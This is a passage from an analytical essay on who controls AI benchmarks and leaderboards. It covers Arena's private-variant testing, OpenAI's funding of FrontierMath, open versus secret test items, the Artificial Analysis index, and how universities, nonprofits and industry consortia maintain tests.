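Singh and colleagues overstate the likely size of the effect. Their paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. A simulation with one fixed spread can't produce both, because testing more variants always raises the expected gain. The two figures imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, which supports Arena's complaint that the paper's spread was arbitrary. Arena's own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and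 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

### Arena's reply and its present rules

Arena also denied giving anyone special treatment. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. However, four of Cohere's entries on the main leaderboard were part of the critics' own experiment. A rule open to everyone also helps a company with 27 variants more than a company with one. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the questions it was tracking rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

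Part of the dispute was about which models count as open. Arena said that open models had 40.9% of its battles and objected that the paper put their share at 8.8%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and lists open-weight models separately at 29.7%. Together they make 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

In an early response, Arena stressed that it published scores only for models that developers had released. Willison was disappointed by this answer and said it skipped over the paper's point that the published score will still be the highest of many if a developer uses the private scores to choose which variant to release.

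Singh and colleagues asked Arena to stop developers from withdrawing scores, cap the number of private variants (they suggested three at a time), retire open and closed models at equal rates, sample models more fairly and list every retired model. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes a public list of retired models and says that public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments. Developers may still test many variants, withdraw them and receive conversation data from the tests.

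The policy also addresses a problem from the Llama 4 launch, when Meta advertised an Arena score for an unreleased version of Maverick. A developer that wants a score at launch through Arena's early access must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ.

Arena now labels a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has enough votes from after its release. Suppose the best of 27 variants enters with 1,000 votes from before its release, and luck is expected to have inflated its score by 22 points. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the old ones, about 7 of those points remain. Counting only the new votes would remove the inflation, however many variants the developer had tried. That would be simpler than a cap, though the developer would keep its advantage in data.

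### When the owner has a stake

A developer can also gain influence over a test by owning its questions. Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 without disclosing OpenAI's funding. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25% on the test, while earlier models had scored below 2%. OpenAI's role became public only after that announcement. Fortune (2025) reports that mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about OpenAI's involvement, and that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure.

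According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set kept back for independent checks. Epoch AI remains free to test any model and publish the results. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the material. A forum user called bruce, citing the Epoch AI mathematician Elliot Glazer, pointed out that the holdout set didn't yet exist in January 2025.

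None of this shows that o3's score was false, but a developer that can see the problems can use them to choose between versions of a model or to adjust its harness, even without training on them. Google and Anthropic could not do this. The disclosure came only after people had read the score and assumed that no developer had seen the problems.

Scale AI has a different stake, because it sells training data to developers and also ranks their models. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Hritik Bansal and Pratyush Maini describe two risks in this arrangement. First, the ranking company has a financial interest in how its clients do. Second, even if everyone is honest, its expert graders may prefer answers from models trained on the company's data. If Scale AI's lawyers teach a model to put the notice period first and then grade contract summaries, that model's summaries will seem clearer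 to them than those of an equally good rival. Hiding the test questions doesn't remove this advantage, because the model learned the graders' preferences from its training data.

In September 2025, Scale AI added SEAL Showdown, a ranking based on votes from contributors in more than 100 countries. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that they are unpaid volunteers who get free access to leading models in return. A wide pool of voters could reduce the problem of house taste if few of them also write training data, but it doesn't change who owns the ranking. Three months earlier, Meta had bought about 49% of Scale AI in a deal that Sacra says implied a value of $29 billion, and Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, had left to lead Meta's AI work. Meta now owns a large part of a company that ranks its own models and its rivals'.

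A company that only hosts tests can also have power over them, because it can decide which leaderboards to feature and can see which files people download. Hugging Face runs the website from which many researchers download models, test questions and leaderboards. In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open, according to The Next Web. Nvidia sells chips to most large developers and also releases its own models. Critics of other testers depend on Hugging Face too. For example, Singh and colleagues took about 14,300 of their leaderboard records from the change history on the site. Nvidia's promise addresses the main worry, but outsiders have no obvious way to enforce it.

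A developer that runs its own benchmark has an obvious interest in the results. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests models on work from 44 occupations and has experienced professionals compare the results with human work without knowing which is which. In the first published results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. A developer that reports losing on its own test gives readers some reason to believe it when it later reports winning. But OpenAI still decides which occupations to include and when to revise the tasks, and one honest result doesn't guarantee that it will make those decisions fairly.

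### The comparison with credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the 1970s the large American agencies began to charge the companies that issue the bonds. Buyers could easily pass the ratings on, and publishers of AI rankings face much the same difficulty.

Standard & Poor's switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used the switch as a natural experiment in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), comparing the agency's ratings with those that Moody's, which already charged issuers, gave the same bonds. Standard & Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch, but afterwards they rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where a favourable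 rating was worth most to the agency or the issuer.

This is good evidence that the source of payment can change an expert's judgement. Comparing two agencies rules out many other explanations, such as a general improvement in the economy, but it can't show which agency was closer to the truth.

The comparison between rating agencies and AI tests is imperfect, partly in Arena's favour. A rating agency can give every customer a high rating, but a leaderboard has only one first place. If Arena unfairly raised OpenAI's position, it would lower the positions of Google and xAI, which also pay. Customers with competing interests can discourage a tester from favouring one of them over another, but they don't protect a small developer that pays nothing.

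Other differences make AI testing harder to trust. Rating agencies rate thousands of bonds, and over time investors can see whether highly rated bonds default less often. No comparable event reveals that a model's score was too high. Agencies also have many issuers as customers, while only a few companies build leading AI models. If a tester has five equally large customers, losing one cuts its revenue by a fifth. This concentration is concerning because Standard & Poor's raised its ratings where expected fees were higher.

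### Remedies

Disclosing who funded a test is the easiest remedy. Our World in Data (2026) now states on its page of FrontierMath scores that OpenAI funded the test and that its GPT models are among those evaluated. Disclosure lets contributors consider the funding when deciding whether to take part, which Epoch AI's mathematicians could not do. It is less useful to someone reading a score, because nobody knows how many points, if any, to subtract for OpenAI's involvement.

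Disclosing attempts would be easier to act on. If Arena published the number of private variants behind each score, readers could use the formula above to estimate how much luck contributed to it. The withdrawn variants' scores would be even more informative, though developers would object to revealing their failed experiments.

Questions that the funder can't see protect equal access better than a promise not to train on them, but there need to be many of them. Suppose OpenAI can see 300 problems and Epoch AI keeps back 50 of the same difficulty. If a model's true success rate is 25% on both sets, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of √(0.1875/300 + 0.1875/50), or 6.6 percentage points. A gap of less than about 13 points could easily be due to chance, so a holdout of that size would expose gross cheating but miss a modest advantage. It also doesn't make the tester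 independent if the tester still hopes for the funder's next contract.

A testing company can assign separate staff to customers and rankings, so that the person judging a doubtful answer never learns who pays. This works well for small judgement calls but less well for large decisions, such as which tests to include, because senior managers usually make those and know where the revenue comes from. Employees on both sides may also own shares in the same company. Outsiders can't easily see whether the separation is real, so it needs an auditor, which raises the same question of who pays.

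Pooled funding reduces a tester's incentive to please the developers it evaluates. Suppose five developers each pay $2 million a year toward a tester's $10 million budget. If each buys its own evaluations, any of them can threaten to leave after a bad result and take a fifth of the budget with it. If they instead commit to paying into a common fund for three years, and people from outside these companies choose the tester, the tester loses no money over a bad result during that time. Getting developers to sign is difficult because one that stays out can still read the published ranking for free. Membership benefits, which consortia have experience with, or a legal duty to pay could solve this.

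A pool also does not remove an interest that all its members share. Every developer would rather announce 90% on an easy test of finding clauses than 40% on a hard test of spotting conflicts, so the five could agree on the easy test without favouring any one of them. If law firms paid a third of the budget and had a vote on the questions, they would have good reason to insist on the hard test.

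## Open and secret test content: who can check a score

A law firm can't vote sensibly on test questions about contracts if it isn't allowed to read them. But each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and developers who see the questions can train their models on them. The maintainer therefore has to decide who may see the questions, which also determines who can check the scores.

### Two meanings of "public"

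People who ask for public benchmarks may mean that anyone should be able to read the test items, or that a public body should maintain the test. These are separate choices, since a public or private maintainer can either publish the items or keep them secret.

| Maintainer | Items public | Items secret |
|---|---|---|
| Public body | A government institute that publishes its whole test | NIST's tests of face-recognition software |
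| Private organisation | Stanford's HELM, OpenAI Evals | The SAT, Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards |

HELM belongs in the bottom row because Stanford is a private university. OpenAI Evals, launched alongside GPT-4 in 2023, is an open collection of tests that anyone can add to. Truong and colleagues report that OpenAI rewarded good contributions with access to GPT-4. The government institute is hypothetical but possible. It could publish all 200 contract questions with their answers, as some education ministries do with old exam papers.

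If NIST keeps its test images secret, outsiders can't repeat its tests, just as they can't repeat Scale AI's. They may have better reasons to trust NIST, which doesn't sell face-recognition software, but they still have to trust it. When a company publishes its test items, outsiders can repeat the test even if they distrust the company.

### The case for secrecy

Contamination can happen by accident, when questions end up in training data that nobody has read. Researchers have also studied the deliberate version, called strategic classification, in which people learn how they will be judged and adapt to it. In the AI case, the tester first chooses a rule for scoring models. The developer then decides how to change its model, and each change costs money. Some changes make the model better at reading contracts, while others only raise the score and are much easier to find when the developer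 knows the questions.

Among the results from this field that Truong and colleagues review is one by Braverman and Garg (2020). They defined a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus what people spend adapting to it, and showed that maximising efficiency requires some randomness. A tester can add randomness by drawing different hidden questions each time. Suppose lawyers write 2,000 contract questions and each test uses a random 200. A developer whose model normally scores 75% gets hold of one full set and trains the model to memorise it. The model will score 100% if the next test reuses that set. If the tester draws a new set, about 20 of the memorised questions come up, and the expected score is 77.5%.

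A tester can also hide the weights. Suppose a developer's budget buys 11 points of improvement in finding clauses, 10 points in spotting conflicts, or half of each. If the tester announces a weight of 2 for both parts, the developer gains 22 by working only on clauses and 21 by splitting the budget, so it ignores conflicts. Now suppose the tester announces only that a coin toss will decide which part gets a weight of 3 and which gets a weight of 1.

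| Developer's choice | Gain if clauses count triple | Gain if conflicts count triple | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses only | 33 | 11 | 22 |
| Half on each | 21.5 | 20.5 | 21 |

A cautious developer will give up one point on average to avoid the risk of gaining only 11. It then works on both parts, and the tester doesn't have to know which one it finds easier. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) found that hidden weights of this kind can work better than the best announced weights when the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the tester does. But a company that reports a dozen benchmarks may not mind one bad result, and would then keep working on clauses alone.

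Secrecy can also backfire. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) showed that hiding a rule can make it less accurate, particularly when the tester doesn't know what people believe the rule to be. If developers wrongly think that a hidden contract test is mostly about finding clauses, they will spend their money on the wrong skill. Bechavod and colleagues (2022) found that when members of a group pool their results to work out a hidden rule, some groups learn more than others and so have a better chance to improve. A company that has submitted 30 models to a secret test probably knows more about it than a university that has submitted one.

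These results depend on what developers would do with the information, so they conflict less than they seem to. Knowing that the test covers conflicts between clauses helps a developer build a better model, while knowing the exact questions mostly helps it cheat.

### The case for openness

Outsiders can do three things with an open test that they can't do with a secret one.

Outside groups can find errors in a benchmark when they can read its questions. This access let FutureHouse challenge the chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam and OpenAI audit SWE-bench Pro.

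Researchers can repeat a HELM run, or at least inspect it. HELM covers 42 scenarios and seven measures, including fairness and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right). Its maintainers use the same prompt format for every model. The models' answers are published, so a researcher who doubts a score can mark them again without paying for a new run.

People who can read a test's questions can also dispute whether it measures what it claims to measure. A law firm that reads the contract test may notice that 150 of its 200 questions only ask the model to find a clause. The firm couldn't learn this from the test's title or a score of 83%.

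Supporters of full openness accept that models will eventually train on the questions, and would keep adding new ones. This position is consistent but expensive, since each new question may remain unseen by models only until developers next collect training data. Even HELM withholds some items in its medical version to comply with health-data rules and protect patients.

### Secret questions with a public design

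Truong and colleagues propose keeping the test content private and publishing the design, with the SAT as their main precedent. The College Board publishes the test's specifications, its reasons for testing what it tests, and studies of how well scores predict college grades for different groups of students. Colleges can also get help running their own validity checks through a service called ACES, so they can find out whether the test works for their purpose without seeing the questions.

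Checking the contract test would require a measure of real work equivalent to college grades. A law firm could have its lawyers rate the models' real work without knowing which model did it, then compare the ratings with the scores. But the College Board has been able to follow students through four years of college, and developers would replace a model several times in that period. Without such a study, people who read an AI test's published design learn mostly what its maker intended the test to measure.

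The proposal is also unclear about whether the scoring rule should be secret. Truong and colleagues would hide the rule and the weights with the rest of the test content, but they also list scoring criteria and methods among the things a maintainer should disclose. This matters because a tester who keeps the weights hidden can change them after seeing the results.

A tester can avoid this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights before the test. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file that contains the weights. It doesn't reveal the contents, but it would change if anyone altered the file. When the tester later publishes the weights, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the weights haven't changed. The same method works for questions and answer keys.

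*The Benchmark Ceiling* reaches a similar recommendation by extending its equation for upkeep:

B(next) = [1 − δ(c, z)] · B + A(H, I, a)

B is still validity, δ is the fraction that wears away, and A is the renewal. Wear increases with the capability of the best models, c, and the items' exposure to developers, z. Renewal increases with access to expert question writers, H, investment, I, and the maintainer's accountability, a. Publishing the items lowers validity by raising z, but the maintainer can raise a, and therefore validity, by publishing its procedures, including who governs the test, how they choose question writers, how they check for contamination, and when they retire old items. Independence from the companies being tested also raises a.

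In the earlier example, validity stays level at 1.39 with a yearly loss of 40% and a gain of 0.56. If publishing the items raises the loss to 60%, validity falls to 1.12 after a year. If the maintainer instead hides the items and publishes its procedures, and this raises the gain to 0.66, validity rises to 1.49.

Esposito and Zhang assume the direction of each effect rather than measuring it, so the opposite results for the two kinds of openness follow from their assumptions. They also leave out the main benefit of open items, which is that outsiders can correct them. In the example, publication adds 0.28 a year in wear. If readers' corrections were worth more than that a year, the open test would be better. That is unlikely for a quiz whose answers models can memorise in one training run, but more plausible for a new test with many faulty tasks.

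### Leaks and hidden errors

Only people who can see hidden test items can find errors in them, and they can miss many, as Epoch AI did in its early spot check of FrontierMath.

Hidden questions also don't stay fully hidden, because the developer of a commercial model can record what testers send to it. The developer doesn't receive the answer key, but it could hire lawyers to answer the 200 contract questions. Testers can keep the questions secret from the developer of an open-weight model by downloading the model and running it on a disconnected computer.

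One way to reduce these problems is rotation, in which maintainers regularly replace some of the questions. Truong and colleagues regard this kind of active upkeep as essential to any private test. But rotation makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose a maintainer replaces 50 of the 200 contract questions, and a model scores 80% on the 150 that remain but only 60% on the new ones, which happen to be harder. Its total falls from 80% to 75% although the model hasn't changed. The maintainer has to use the 150 shared questions to estimate how much harder the new set is and adjust the scores.

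If the maintainer publishes the 50 retired questions, outsiders can look for errors in them. If they find five wrong answers, and the maintainer chose at random which questions to retire, the error rate in the whole test is about 10%, give or take 8 points. Delayed release also discourages carelessness, since question writers know that their mistakes will become public. But it comes too late for a customer who had to choose a model while the questions were still in use.

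A trusted inspector can check live questions under a promise of confidentiality. The inspection has to be thorough, because a small sample can miss the errors. If 20 of a test's 200 questions are faulty and the inspector reads a random 20, the chance of seeing no faulty question is about 11%. The inspector also needs the right to publish the number of errors, even if the maintainer objects.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Cheng, Wohnig and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, a community-governed test that combines several of these ideas. It would run models under sealed conditions, like a supervised exam, draw the items from a bank that contributors keep renewing, and publish material after a delay. Sealed runs address the leak to developers most directly, and they are fairly easy to arrange for open-weight models. The developer of a commercial model would have to install it on a machine from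 which the developer can't copy the questions and the tester can't copy the model. Companies that guard their weights closely may refuse, and a tester with no legal power can't force them.

### An index built mostly on secret tests

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, the first version to put most of the weight on private material. Artificial Analysis lists nine tests in its methodology.

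| Test | What it covers | Weight | What is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | Questions |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 15% | Questions |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge and false claims | 15% | Questions |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research physics | 10% | Answers |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office software | 5% | Questions |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work on a command line | 15% | Nothing |
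| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 10% | Nothing |
| HLE-Diamond | Specialist knowledge and reasoning | 10% | Nothing |
| GDP.pdf | Long professional documents | 5% | Nothing |

The first five add up to 60%, the figure in IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). Without CritPt, whose questions aren't secret, the share is 50%.

Artificial Analysis hides the questions but is fairly open about procedure. For AA-Briefcase, for example, it publishes the agent's instructions, the harness code, a small sample dataset and the names of the AI models that mark the work. It also says it is confident that its index is a more useful summary than any other metric. To support that claim, it would need a study comparing index scores with customers' later experience, as the College Board compares test scores with students' later grades.

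Press accounts differ on which model led the new index because the lead changed a day after launch. IT之家 put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points, while Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 59. Dated headlines below Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) show that the company announced version 5 of the index on 27 October and declared Gemini 4 Carbon the new leader on 28 October. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 later overtook Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.

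According to IT之家, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the top model on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5. The 12-point gap understates the difference, because it counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 but whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, hadn't yet released the weights. The best models that people could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, which put them 26 points behind Opus 5.5.

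IT之家 thinks private questions removed the inflation that developers had built up in their scores on public ones. This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the widest gaps it singles out between open-weight models and the leaders are on two tests with public questions. On HLE-Diamond, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%, a difference that, with the test's 10% weight, accounts for 3.1 of the 12 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34% and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 63%. On FrontierCode 2.0, which is private, DeepSeek's model scored 28%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%.

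This evidence weakens the contamination explanation but doesn't refute it. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test, with 67%. This could be because its developer trained for that test or because the model is good at command-line work. A new public test is also almost as good as a secret one, because nobody has had time to train on it. Version 5 may therefore have removed some inflation even where it used public questions.

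Harder tasks probably explain more of the change. In April 2026, the best open-weight models were 6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the index used at the time, but Artificial Analysis found much larger gaps on the hardest tests.

| Test, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Three leading open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 44% | 34–36% |
| CritPt | 27% | 4–12% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 61% | 43–46% |

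GPT-5.5 would have averaged 44 on an equally weighted index of only these three tests. A model that matched the best open-weight score on every test would have averaged 31.3. The gap would have been almost 13 points, about the same as on version 5, with no change in how secret the questions were.

Version 5 also has a different mix, with two new benchmarks, three upgraded ones, and equal weights again for its four categories. The harder tests and the new mix arrived together, so their effects are difficult to separate without every model's score on every test in both versions.

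To isolate the effect of contamination, a tester could give the same models two equally difficult sets of tasks, one published a year earlier and one secret. If open-weight models scored 10 points lower on the secret set and closed models only 2 points lower, contamination would be the natural explanation for the 8-point difference. Until someone runs this experiment, the drop in open-weight models' scores is better evidence that they struggle with hard tasks than that their earlier scores were inflated.

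### One model with two scores

Even when the questions are secret, a score also depends on the harness, the software used to run the model on the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and humans can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two results that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation published on the same day in September 2026, after testing the model that month. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context during a long task.

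Astra's failure rate was thus 37.3% in the standard harness and 0.1% in OpenAI's. Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. The foundation uses the score from the standard harness for comparisons because that harness is the same for every developer's model. A customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's software may care more about the higher score. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score from the standard harness would be misleading, as would describing the difference between Astra's two scores as progress.

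How long a model may think also has a large effect on its score. IT之家 reports that Opus 5.5's index score rises by 23 points between its low and maximum settings, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. The 23-point difference is almost twice the 12-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Changing the AI model that marks the answers can affect scores too. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced new marking models and a new version of one test. Scores rose slightly, but the ranking stayed much the same.

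### What a reported score must state

Esposito and Zhang would require companies that rely on benchmark scores for regulatory compliance to disclose how hard the items are, whether anyone has tested for contamination, who wrote the hardest items and how they were paid, and when the maintainer last made a substantial update. These disclosures cover the test but not the run. A reader also needs to know how the tester got this particular number, which for the contract test might look like this:

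| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Construct and evidence | Finding clauses and conflicts in English-language leases; scores compared with blind ratings by 12 lawyers |
| Version and date | Version 1.2, run on 3 October 2026; for an index, also the tests and their weights |
| Model and settings | The exact public release, at high effort, for $0.40 a question |
| Harness | The maintainer's standard harness, with a search tool and at most 50 steps |
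| Marking | Exact match or a listed alternative; no AI marker; every question counts equally |
| Result and uncertainty | 75%, the average of five runs, give or take 6 points; unanswered questions count as failures |
| Earlier attempts | Three other variants of the model, with their scores |
| Exposure | Questions and answers secret; the developer's servers received the questions in two earlier tests |
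| Upkeep | Last corrected in August; outsiders found errors in 2% of the retired questions |
| Interests | Who wrote the test, who ran it and who paid |

Even when the questions are secret, outsiders can read the harness code and check that the tested model matches the one on sale, but they can't see how many variants the developer tried in private or how often its servers received the questions. They have to rely on what the developer and the maintainer report about these, so an inspector with access to both companies' records should check them first.

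## Universities, nonprofits and industry consortia as maintainers

Few customers will see a maintainer's records of private tests and leaks, so most have to judge how far to trust the maintainer itself. Universities, nonprofits and industry consortia all maintain AI benchmarks, and customers can compare these maintainers by asking who pays, who decides on changes, who may submit a model, who checks the results, and what happens when the test is no longer useful.

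### Universities

A university group usually pays for a benchmark out of a research grant, and the benchmark's authors decide on any changes. If they publish everything, anyone can test a model and check the result. This costs the public very little, but it works only if the authors release working software and maintain it after the paper comes out.

*BetterBench* gives some idea of how often benchmark makers manage this. Its Stanford-led team scored 24 benchmarks, 16 for general-purpose models and 8 for other kinds of AI, against 46 criteria. The criteria came from published research and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. At least two people reviewed each benchmark and gave it 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each criterion. The team considers an average of 10 reasonably good.

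| Stage | Example of a criterion | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The makers define the ability they want to test | 10.8 |
| Implementation | A script reproduces the first published results | 6.2 |
| Documentation | The makers report statistical significance | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | Users have a way to report faults | 9.6 |

Of the 24 benchmarks, 17 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the original results, and another 4 had a script that reproduced only some of the results. MMLU had the lowest overall quality score, 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. Developers announcing GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini reported results on both benchmarks without mentioning the difference in quality.

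The team sorted the benchmarks by the kind of model they test, not by who made them, so the scores can't show whether universities do better or worse than companies. A high design score also doesn't establish that a test measures what it is meant to measure, which experts in each field would have to judge. Similarly, a benchmark can earn maintenance points for having a feedback channel even if nobody answers the messages.

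Academic careers probably explain part of the gap between design and implementation. A doctoral student who spends three months writing a new benchmark gets a paper, and every developer who uses the test may cite it. If she spends that time correcting somebody else's answer key, she may get no paper, and the citations still go to the original paper. Conference reviewers can judge the design from the text, but few will install the software. After a few years the grant ends, and the student who knows how the code works graduates and takes another job.

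*BetterBench* offers a different explanation, that makers don't know what a good benchmark requires, and supplies a checklist. A checklist should help with omissions that are easy to fix, such as a missing contact address, but it doesn't provide money to rewrite 50 saturated questions. A university could do more by hiring a permanent engineer to maintain its most-used tests, or by handing them to an organisation with paid maintainers.

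### Nonprofits

A nonprofit can employ such staff as long as donors keep giving. ARC Prize Foundation, Epoch AI and METR all accept something from the companies whose models they test, but they set different limits on what they will take.

| Nonprofit | Money from AI developers | Other support or interests | Limits it sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize Foundation | Donations | Free use of models | Sponsors have no say over tests or results |
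| Epoch AI | Fees for evaluations and other work | Shares in AI and chip companies | Editorial independence; ownership of its future benchmarks |
| METR | None | Free use of models | No donations from employees of leading AI companies |

ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI puzzles. Its early 2025 appeal to donors, *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, says that its founders, François Chollet and Mike Knoop, paid for everything in 2024. The foundation's *Announcing ARC Prize Verified* reports that five AI developers later became sponsors to support work on ARC-AGI-3.

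*ARC Prize Verified*, which sets out the ARC Prize Foundation's testing policy, says that sponsors get no special influence over what the foundation tests, when it publishes or how it designs new benchmarks. But in an earlier appeal, the foundation told donors that some of them could join advisory groups and contribute to the criteria for new benchmarks, and that large contributors might get a seat on the board. It repeated the offer in a later version of the appeal. The two statements are compatible if the offer excludes AI developers, and the foundation could easily state that it does.

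Board and staff members must disclose any interest in a developer and stay out of decisions about testing its models. Two of the three board members listed in the appeal, Chollet and Knoop, also worked at the AI company Ndea. If Ndea submitted a model to that board, only the third member, foundation president Greg Kamradt, could vote on it. Three outside academics review the foundation's methods, but not each result.

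The foundation's main leaderboard is hard for newcomers to enter because a commercial model's provider must take in more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with so many customers has to build a model that is good at more than puzzles. Smaller developers can post scores on a community leaderboard, which the foundation usually doesn't verify. The foundation tests each model only once, at a cost of at most $10,000, so a lucky run isn't averaged out. Readers can still inspect a good deal, including replays of a model's moves in each ARC-AGI-3 puzzle.

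The foundation tries to slow leaks by requiring developers to agree not to keep its hidden puzzles. It concedes that some may leak anyway, so it tracks the gap between scores on public and hidden puzzles and releases a new version about once a year. ARC-AGI-1 lasted more than five years. The foundation hoped ARC-AGI-3 would last at least three, but GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in the standard harness in the year the benchmark came out.

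Epoch AI depends heavily on one donor, the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more since 2022, and those with stated amounts total about $50 million. Coefficient Giving gave about $48 million of that (96%), including $22.7 million in October 2026. A donor this large can affect which subjects a research institute studies, even if it never comments on a score.

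The institute also works for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Its list of work for OpenAI includes a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026, which suggests that OpenAI paid for at least some of the checking behind that year's corrections. OpenAI also funded the original test, and it has an interest in which answers the maintainer decides are wrong.

After the dispute over FrontierMath, Epoch AI promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks and to give AI companies equitable access, for example by publishing the tests or offering access to any company for a fee. Epoch AI holds shares in AI and chip companies as part of a diversified portfolio, reasoning that any gains would give it more money when its work matters most. Holding shares across the sector would give it little reason to favour one developer's model, though perhaps a slight reason to welcome news of rapid progress.

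METR, which studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, is the strictest of the three about funding. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It still relies on AI companies to let it use their models for free. If a developer stopped doing so, METR could pay to use the public version, but it might no longer see unreleased models or the company's internal evidence.

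Refusing AI companies' money also makes it harder for a nonprofit to hire people who understand the companies' work. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, elizabethbarnes explains that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff. So even if a nonprofit takes no money from developers, its costs can still depend on the salaries they pay.

### How rival computer makers came to share tests

Computer makers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when each advertised speed figures from tests that suited its own machines. In 1985 the database researcher Jim Gray and colleagues described a standard test, based on a bank recording deposits and withdrawals, in the trade magazine *Datamation*. Vendors adopted it but changed the rules in their own favor, so buyers still couldn't compare the results.

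In 1988, vendors formed the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) to agree on benchmark rules. Workstation makers founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) the same year to measure processor speed. Both are nonprofits whose members include competing companies. SPEC sells copies of its tests, and its members review results before SPEC publishes them.

A vendor that wants a TPC result usually has to hire a TPC-certified auditor. It then publishes a full report, with the system's price and enough detail for others to examine the configuration. Advertisements that quote a result must follow the TPC's fair-use rules, which forbid misleading comparisons. The vendor pays the auditor, as bond issuers pay rating agencies, but competitors have a reason to look for mistakes in the report and can challenge it.

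Vendors still found ways to do well on the test without improving the product much. SPEC's first set of processor tests had ten programs, and compiler optimizations made one of them, matrix300, run many times faster. SPEC averaged the ten results with a geometric mean (the tenth root of their product), so making one program eight times faster would raise the overall score by 23% even if the other nine stayed the same. SPEC dropped matrix300 from its next set in 1992.

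The TPC faced a problem closely resembling contamination. The questions in TPC-D, a test of business analysis from the 1990s, were public, and vendors learned to have the database work out much of the answer in advance. In 1999 the TPC replaced TPC-D with two tests, one that restricted this method and one that allowed it. It had already retired its first two tests in 1995. A retired test produces no new official results, so vendors can't keep advertising new wins on it the way AI developers could with MMLU.

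### Licences that forbid publishing results

Database vendors also tried to control who could publish test results. In 1983 David DeWitt of the University of Wisconsin and two colleagues published a comparison of database systems in which Oracle's did badly. Oracle later added a licence term forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without permission, and other vendors copied it. People in the industry call this a DeWitt clause.

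Such a clause lets a vendor publish favorable results and block other people's unfavorable ones. Suppose ten universities test a product, and six find it slower than its rival while four find it faster. If the vendor allows only the four to publish, readers will conclude that the product is faster. Researchers often responded by hiding the product's name, which protected them but made their results much less useful to buyers.

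An AI developer could put the same condition in its terms for selling access to a model. A free licence for the benchmark would not prevent this, because the restriction would apply to the model. A consortium can address the problem by requiring its members to agree that others may publish results on their products.

### MLCommons and its two kinds of test

MLCommons is the closest AI equivalent of the TPC. It grew out of the community behind MLPerf, a set of speed tests that began in 2018, and became a separate organisation in 2020. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a board that balances academics, small companies and large ones. Under American tax law, MLCommons is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the category for trade associations.

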